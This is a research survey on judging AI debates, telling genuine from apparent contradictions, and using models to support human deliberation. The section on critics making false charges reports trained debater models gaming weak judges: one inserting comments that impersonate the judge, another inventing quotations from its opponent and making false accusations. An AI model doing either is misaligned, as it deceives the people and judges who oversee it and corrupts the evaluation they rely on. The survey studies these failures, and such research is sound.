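A judge who can't tell real contradictions from apparent ones can penalize an honest debater. Suppose the debater says in one round that an iceberg weighs as much as the water it displaces, and in another that it weighs slightly more. Both are true, because "weight" has two meanings. The iceberg's downward force on the water equals the weight of the displaced water, but its mass times gravity is slightly larger, because the air also holds the iceberg up a little. If the debater explains this, a judge who doesn't know the physics may take the explanation for an evasion.

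This mistake can make the honest debater lose the debate. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. Under the milder judging rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a debater who shifts or contradicts their own argument loses credibility. Such rules are sensible if the judge can tell a clarification from a shift.

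The judge can also fail to catch a dishonest debater. In the iceberg argument, when the opponent objects that the total displacement hasn't changed, the debater can reply that they meant only the ice. The distinction is real, since the ice alone does displace more water. But the debater then has no argument that the water will spill.

The judge can therefore check the argument without knowing much physics, by replacing the disputed word with its stated meaning everywhere and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "The ice alone displaces more water, so the water spills over" has an obvious gap. The check won't catch every ad hoc distinction, because a debater can invent one that fits the whole argument but that they would reject in any other case.

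If developers use the verdicts for training, these mistakes will probably also change how the models argue. An honest debater that loses whenever it clarifies a term has an incentive to leave out qualifications, even when the answer is misleading without them. Winning with invented distinctions also gives a dishonest debater an incentive to invent more.

### What the judge learns from a flag

Suppose a judge is trying to decide whether a debater is honest and starts with even odds. The opponent points to two of the debater's statements that look contradictory, and the judge either flags them as a genuine conflict or doesn't. Assume for now that a dishonest debater's statements always genuinely conflict and an honest debater's only appear to. With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $FA$, the chance that a flagged debater is dishonest is then the judge's precision at even odds:

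$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{H}{H + FA}$$

When a judge with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms flags a debater, it should be 80 percent sure that the debater is dishonest. With 92 percent hits and 45 percent false alarms, as in the invented example of a model whose user accuses someone else, the figure is only 67 percent. The second judge's flags are weaker evidence because it also flags so many honest debaters. When it doesn't flag a debater, the chance of dishonesty falls to 13 percent, compared with 20 percent for the first judge.

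The assumption often fails because honest debaters sometimes contradict themselves by accident, and a well-prepared liar may be consistent. The table shows the chance that a flagged debater is dishonest when only some debaters of each kind, honest and dishonest, genuinely contradict themselves.

| Dishonest debaters in genuine conflict | Honest debaters in genuine conflict | Judge with 80% hits, 20% false alarms | Judge with 92% hits, 45% false alarms |
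|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 67% |
| 60% | 20% | 64% | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 42% | 46% |

In the third row, a flag doesn't help identify the dishonest debater, however good the judge is at recognizing contradictions. In the last row, it points to the wrong debater, which could happen if the dishonest debater had rehearsed and the honest one was thinking aloud.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a debate than on a test, because the opponent chooses which statements to challenge. A skilled opponent will look for pairs of statements that this judge is likely to mistake for contradictions.

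A debate does offer one way to reduce the damage. If each debater accuses the other, the judge can ask which of the two has the worse contradiction instead of judging each charge separately. Under the signal detection model from the previous section, and the same assumption about who genuinely conflicts, the chance of choosing correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

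where $\Phi$ is the share of the normal curve below a given point. The two judges' sensitivities were 1.68 and 1.53, so they would be right 88 and 86 percent of the time, up from 80 and 73.5 percent when judging one debater at a time. The comparison nearly removes the gap between them because a lower threshold affects both debaters equally. If only one debater makes accusations, the lower threshold applies only to the other, so an honest debater who is too polite to accuse anyone is at a disadvantage.

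### Critics who make false charges

No published debate experiment seems to measure how well judges tell real contradictions from apparent ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because some critics in its experiments learned to make false accusations.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained to play two roles: Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's answer was correct, and Bob received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. When trained without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with Bob and 72.6 percent without him, compared with 77.3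 percent for a model trained with an automatic answer checker.

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob now mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

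A critic that invents quotations could easily invent a contradiction too, although these charges were not of self-contradiction. A program could catch invented quotations by checking each one against the transcript, as Barnes and colleagues do for references to earlier text. It couldn't stop a critic from quoting two compatible statements accurately and calling them contradictory. To catch that, the judge has to hear the accused's answer and understand it.

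Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no measurable benefit from replies. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. Their critic was free to agree with the proposed answer, whereas Bob earned nothing by agreeing unless the judge still rejected the answer. That may be why replies mattered more in the study by Kenton and colleagues. Dropping replies to save money seems risky when the critic has an incentive to make false charges.

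Adding a critic improved the judge's average F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of Elasky and colleagues' five critic-judge pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic to summarize.

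A judge of contradictions could fail in the same way by repeating that "the critic found a contradiction" without rereading the two statements. A judge can check code by working through a counterexample, but a claimed contradiction may depend on a disputed word that the transcript doesn't define.

### Human judges and weaker models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one claim, which might be the false one. The researchers did not assign beliefs to the model judges in the table.

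| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human improvement of 16 points is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the people who read debates happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 of them, which is too few to be confident that 57.6 percent is better than guessing.

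Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument. They were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous language and end up saying the same thing in different words. The rule makes debates clearer, but it forbids the shifts of meaning that cross-examination is supposed to expose. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how judges would handle a debater who tried them.

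*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by a smaller amount, 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves. This is consistent with Carro and colleagues' title, because a model can be more accurate than people after a debate and still have learned less from it, as happened with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.

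Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could mislead human judges. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to dominate the rest of the debate. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

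The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single technique had a significant effect. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. They did not test invented distinctions, but a debater could easily present one in jargon, and these results give some reason to think the jargon would help the debater.

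Using several model judges may not settle such cases. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a jury of models judged 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions. The researchers gave up on using the verdicts for their main conclusions. The figure doesn't show what the jurors disagreed about, so it isn't evidence that contradictions caused the disagreement.

### Consistency checks between rounds

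*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that questions a model in a similar way, but without an opponent or judge. The program reads the model's explanation of an answer, writes yes-or-no questions, and works out how the model should reply if it is consistent. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency. Limiting replies to yes or no makes scoring easy, but it prevents the model from answering "yes, except in one case." In a debate, such a program would need to let the debater explain a mismatch before the judge counted it.

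*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically why checking one statement at a time can be too lenient. In the protocol it analyzes, one debater estimates a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any estimate. A judge rejects an estimate only if the error is large enough. A debater can therefore bias every estimate slightly in the same direction, win the debate, and still reveal information about a question the judge never asked. The amount of information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

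One proposed remedy for small numerical biases is to look for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. The proposal wasn't tested on any models, and such biases aren't contradictions. But a debater can also shift the meaning of a word gradually, with each use close enough to the last to seem harmless. To catch this, a judge should compare the latest use with the first as well as with the one just before it.

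### A direct test

Researchers could measure the two failures by editing existing debates on questions with known answers. They would give one debater, the honest one in some copies and the dishonest one in others, a pair of statements that either conflict or only appear to, with matched wording as in the free-speech item. This makes four versions of each debate. The opponent would make the same accusation in all four, and the accused debater would get to reply in half the copies.

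The judge should give two verdicts, one on whether the accused debater contradicted themselves and one on which answer to the question is right. If an honest debater makes a real contradiction on a minor point, the judge should say so but not award the debate to the other side because of it.

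## Using the model to help people deliberate

How likely a contradiction should be before a model flags it depends on who will act on the flag and how. A debate judge has to decide who won, but people who are still working out what they think can respond to a possible contradiction by asking another question.

### What each mistake costs

If a model wrongly flags two of a person's views as conflicting, the person may give up a view they had good reason to hold. If it misses a real conflict, they go on relying on two views that can't both be right.

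If a model wrongly flags compatible demands as contradictory, a group looking for common ground may reject a plan that all its members could have accepted. The group may also adopt a plan whose promises can't all be kept if the model misses a real contradiction.

When a journalist or citizen uses a model to check a politician's statements, wrongly flagging a contradiction can lead to an unfair public accusation, while missing a real one lets the politician promise incompatible things to different audiences.

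Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$ and a miss costs $C_M$. Acting on a suspected conflict is then worthwhile if the probability $p$ that it is genuine satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

If printing a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing a true one, a newspaper should be more than 90 percent sure before it prints. Asking the politician's office a needless question does much less harm. If missing a real inconsistency is four times as bad as asking a needless question, the newspaper needs to be only 20 percent sure to ask. The newspaper's detector in the earlier example was right in 32 percent of its reports, so its reports would justify asking a question but not printing an accusation.

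The same applies in private. If the model mistakes a consistent position for a contradiction, telling the person "You are contradicting yourself" does more harm than asking "Did you mean this to cover every case?"

### Agreement that hides a disagreement

People can also seem to agree when they don't. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees. The lead means an old Lua codebase that their client still uses, but the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, a modern system with a similar name. An ambiguous word can hide incompatible plans, as it does here, as well as make compatible positions look opposed.

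The transcript contains no contradictions that would reveal this problem, so Liu and colleagues have a model write a few multiple-choice questions, such as which version of Torch the engineer should study. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, they may have a disagreement they didn't know about.

Real transcripts don't come with a list of hidden disagreements, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write 300 test conversations with disagreements planted in them. Another model played the participants and answered the questions. The table shows how well GPT-5.4 found the planted disagreements, in percent.

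| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the disagreements directly | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| Write questions for the participants | 44.7 | 57.7 | 49.5 |
| Write questions after reading the participants' private goals and assumptions | 80.3 | 84.3 | 82.0 |

All nine models in the comparison did better with questions. One likely reason is that listing a disagreement requires the model to guess what each person meant, while asking a useful question only requires it to suspect that they might have meant different things.

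The last row suggests that the models mainly lacked information. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 75.8 percent when it could read the private goals and assumptions, far above GPT-5.4's score without them. The test's design partly explains the jump, since the planted disagreements come from that private material. But the Torch conversation also depends on missing information, because even a careful reader can't tell from the text which version the lead had in mind.

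Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write better questions and tried it on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. After answering the questions, the participants judged whether each split in their answers revealed a real disagreement they hadn't already discussed. The trained model found 2.89 of these per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. These two models and the untrained Qwen3-8B together found 87 different disagreements, nearly five per meeting.

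Some of these disagreements may not have existed before the question. A person who has never thought about a point still has to pick an option, and two people who pick at random will often differ. Adding an "I haven't decided" option would help. The study also didn't follow the projects to see how many of the disagreements would have caused trouble. In a separate test with teams of AI agents, the trained model's questions raised the share of problems solved from 24.6 to 35.4 percent, while telling the agents to reconsider raised it to 26.2 percent.

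### Asking about an apparent conflict

The same method should work for apparent conflicts, although nobody seems to have tested it on them. A model that only reads two positions has to guess the person's background assumptions, but the person can state them. For example, someone who supports free speech and a ban on false drug advertisements can say whether their idea of free speech includes false advertising.

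People may answer differently once they know they are being accused of inconsistency. Cross-examination solves this problem for AI debaters by questioning an earlier copy of the debater. People can't be copied, but a model can ask them about the assumption behind a possible conflict before it points out the conflict.

A model that only asks people to define their terms would miss most of the disagreements planted in the test conversations. Differences over what a term refers to made up only 24.2 percent of them. The rest included different standards for success, different ideas of how far a plan extends, and different facts that people took for granted.

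### Tools that separate kinds of disagreement

Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, present a tool that compares how different worldviews respond to the same argument. It looks for four sources of disagreement:

- Values: one side cares most about liberty and the other about equality.
- Definitions: "freedom" means the absence of coercion to one side and the ability to flourish to the other.
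- Assumptions: one side relies on a factual or moral premise that the other doesn't share.
- Priorities: both sides hold the same values but rank them differently.

Disagreements over definitions and disagreements over values call for different responses. People who define "freedom" differently may find that they agree once each explains the word, but defining terms won't settle a disagreement between people who rank liberty and equality differently.

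In an evaluation, 52 people rated their understanding of a tool's analysis of disagreements at 4.07 out of 5 on average, and three philosophy students rated theirs at 4.33. Stieger and colleagues didn't test whether the analysis was correct. The tool also relies on six fixed profiles, such as "Libertarian" and "Communist". Real people rarely fit one exactly, so a profile can suggest which premise to ask someone about but can't show that they accept it. The students often disagreed about the profiles too, and their ratings of how much a given dimension mattered to a worldview differed by at least 5 points on a 10-point scale in 39 percent of cases.

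CONSIDER is a prototype that asks the user directly. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, designed it for topics like abortion and war, on which they don't expect people to converge. It has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. A model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
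3. A second model writes a profile of someone who holds an opposing view.
4. A third argues from that profile and tries to work out whether the dispute is about facts or about which values should come first.
5. Further models analyze where the two sides agreed, disagreed or might still agree.

Writing the opposing profile in advance is meant to stop the opponent from drifting toward the user's opinion, a form of sycophancy. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but there is no evidence yet that it helps users understand their own values or other people's.

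### Searching for a deal both sides could accept

Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, use a more mathematical method to look for peace agreements that both sides could accept. They treat an agreement as a set of clauses. Each clause that a citizen favors supports the agreements that include it and attacks those that leave it out, and the reverse holds for clauses the citizen opposes. The citizen's reasons strengthen or weaken these supports and attacks. Every agreement starts with a neutral score of 0.5, and the method proposes those that score above 0.5 after it combines both citizens' arguments.

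In their example, an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognize Israel and opposes a freeze on settlement building, while a Palestinian wants the freeze and opposes recognition. They disagree on both clauses, but each has some doubts about opposing the clause the other wants, so an agreement that includes both clauses gets the highest combined score. This result is useful because looking at the clauses one at a time would suggest that the two have nothing to agree on.

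But the method also proposes recognition without a freeze, which the Palestinian ranks last of the four possible agreements. The Israeli's strong support makes up for the Palestinian's opposition in the combined score. A search for common ground that averages people's scores can therefore hide a real conflict. Requiring an agreement to score above 0.5 for each citizen would leave only the one with both clauses.

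Cavatorta and Rago compared their method with a survey of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, who had ranked 64 possible agreements. The method's ranking had a correlation of 0.448 with the survey's, so it captured some of what people preferred. It was much less informative about which agreements people would accept. The method put 63 of the 64 above the status quo, while the survey put 56 above it. This gave the method a precision of 87.3 percent and a recall of 98.2 percent, both slightly lower than if it had accepted all 64.

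### Writing a statement for the group

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

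In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were also less divided afterward.

The system looks for wording that people will endorse, which doesn't necessarily reconcile their positions. Two members can both endorse "the voting age should reflect young people's maturity" even if one thinks 16-year-olds are mature and the other doesn't. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the statements were informative in small groups but warn that larger groups might get short, bland ones. They suggest that the system could ask a member clarifying questions when its prediction of that member's preference is uncertain. Before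 treating the winning statement as an agreement, a group could also answer a few multiple-choice questions about what it commits them to, as in the meetings study.

*Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate for people, which saves them the time of reading and writing as a discussion develops. But a representative has to guess at any assumption that the person it represents never mentioned, and hidden disagreements and apparent conflicts depend on those assumptions.

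In other studies, models facilitated live discussions, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the right candidate. With either of two kinds of AI facilitation, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided real money among charities. Facilitation didn't significantly increase consensus, but it measurably steered the discussions, and participants preferred having it. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

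The results may differ because the tasks differ. A group choosing a candidate can be wrong because someone didn't share a fact, and a facilitator can draw that fact out. People who value different charities may still disagree when they know all the facts.

### Smoothing over real conflicts

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that models reason poorly across real differences of value, even though they sound good at it. The evidence comes from 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics taken from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful as people and justified their views about as well, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

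Flechtner measures group reasoning with the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI). Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, $\rho_C$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $\rho_P$ is the correlation between their policy rankings. Then

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P|$$

The average is over all pairs. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, their DRI is 0.2. It would be 1 if the two correlations were equal, even if both were strongly negative. A group therefore scores high when its members differ about policies only as much as they differ about the reasons, whether or not they agree.

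Deliberation raised the index by about 0.099 in the human assemblies but only 0.029 among the agents, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The agents' index rose most on a concrete question about a bridge and fell on contested ones, such as begging and healthcare reform. The agents' views also started out only about a third as far apart as people's.

In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents opposing views based on real participants' answers. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies. Flechtner interprets this as the agents fitting their values to their preferred policies. An assistant with the same habit would be good at inventing reasons why a person's positions fit together.

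However, these groups contained no people, so the results don't show that a model smooths over differences when it helps people talk to each other. Flechtner accepts that models can help, for example by raising considerations that a participant might have overlooked, as long as people still do the reasoning. Flechtner's criticism of the Habermas Machine is that people's liking for a statement doesn't show whether they worked through their differences, not that its results are wrong. Measuring the DRI before and after a session would help show whether they had.

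*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together in their own way. Designers can partly address this concern by having the tool count a clearly stated disagreement as a success. For example, two neighbors might learn that one would accept higher taxes for a new library and the other wouldn't, which a vaguer statement that both could sign would hide.

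### Reading too much into a remark

A model looking for hidden assumptions may find them in remarks that have almost no content. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, asked ten experts and six open models whether a facilitator should step in during excerpts from real discussions. In 36 cases, no expert agreed with the models' majority. The experts said no intervention was needed 61 percent of the time in these cases, compared with 6 percent for the models. Some of these excerpts were little more than "Thank you", "Yes" or "Hi".

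The models also missed hostility. In one exchange, a person answered a crude personal remark by calling it a poor argument. All ten experts wanted a facilitator to discourage this behavior, but three models identified something to encourage.

These were the most extreme disagreements in the study, and the models were older, so current models may do much better. How readily the models call for an intervention also depends on the task. When Tsirmpas and colleagues asked the same models to predict when a real facilitator would speak, some hardly ever predicted an intervention.

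An assistant can reduce overreading by quoting the exact words behind each position before it alleges a conflict. A quote such as "Thank you" is weak evidence that someone holds a particular position. The assistant should also be free to report no conflicts.

### Pressure toward tidy views

An assistant that treats every value tension as a fault may talk people out of values they had good reason to keep. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticize chatbots that treat movement toward the middle of an opinion scale as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also have become tired or deferred to a confident-sounding chatbot. Measuring success by the number of contradictions a person resolves would have the same flaw.

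They also warn of *belief offloading*, in which people come to rely on the system to form and maintain their moral beliefs. A user who repeatedly approves a model's summaries of their views may adopt the model's vocabulary and framing. Asking the user to correct each summary only partly protects against this, because approving a fluent summary is easier than writing one.

But an assistant that keeps quiet to avoid influencing people still affects what they end up believing, and someone whose views really conflict may want to know. It seems better for the assistant to describe the problem accurately and accept "I want to keep both and haven't decided how to balance them" as an answer. If the conflict is real, the assistant should add that this answer postpones the choice.

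### A procedure for one conversation

Suppose Elena is discussing housing with an assistant. She says residents should decide what gets built in their neighborhood, and later says the state should make wealthy suburbs accept apartment buildings.

1. **Restate both positions.** The assistant puts each position in a sentence, staying close to Elena's words, and asks her to correct it. She changes "wealthy suburbs" to "suburbs that have built almost nothing in twenty years". CONSIDER has a similar step, but nobody has tested whether it improves people's thinking.

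2. **Name the premise that would make them clash.** Here it is that deciding what gets built includes the right to refuse all apartments. If Elena accepts this, her positions genuinely conflict, because the state would be overriding a right that she thinks residents have. The evidence for this step is indirect. GPT-5.4's questions uncovered 58 percent of the planted disagreements between people, which suggests that models can often find an unstated premise but also miss many.

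3. **Ask whether she accepts it.** The assistant asks about her own street first, before mentioning any conflict: if her neighbors voted against all new apartments, should that settle the matter? She can answer yes, no or "I haven't decided". She says no, because residents should control a building's size and design but not keep newcomers out. This step has the best evidence, from the 18 meetings, although those questions compared different people's views and not two views held by one person.

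4. **Offer a distinction and state its cost.** The assistant suggests that residents may decide how their neighborhood grows but not whether it grows. This makes the two positions compatible. The cost is that Elena's own street couldn't refuse apartments either, and nor could a poor neighborhood that fears rising rents. The study of reconciling explanations suggests that models can often find a distinction, but it didn't test whether they can state its cost or hold back when a conflict is genuine. If Elena had answered yes in the previous step, the assistant should have said that her positions conflict and offered no distinction.

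5. **Leave the choice to her.** Elena could accept the distinction and its cost. She could let neighborhoods refuse apartments once they have built their share, but then somebody has to decide what a fair share is. She could also give up one of her positions, or think about it for longer. No study shows that people end up with better views when an assistant stops here, but the steering in the charity experiment is a reason for it not to push.

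A journalist can follow the same steps, but the politician isn't there to answer, so the third step becomes a question to the politician's office. If the office doesn't reply, that doesn't mean the politician accepts the premise. The journalist can print the two statements and the unanswered question, but shouldn't call the statements a contradiction unless hardly anyone could reject the premise.
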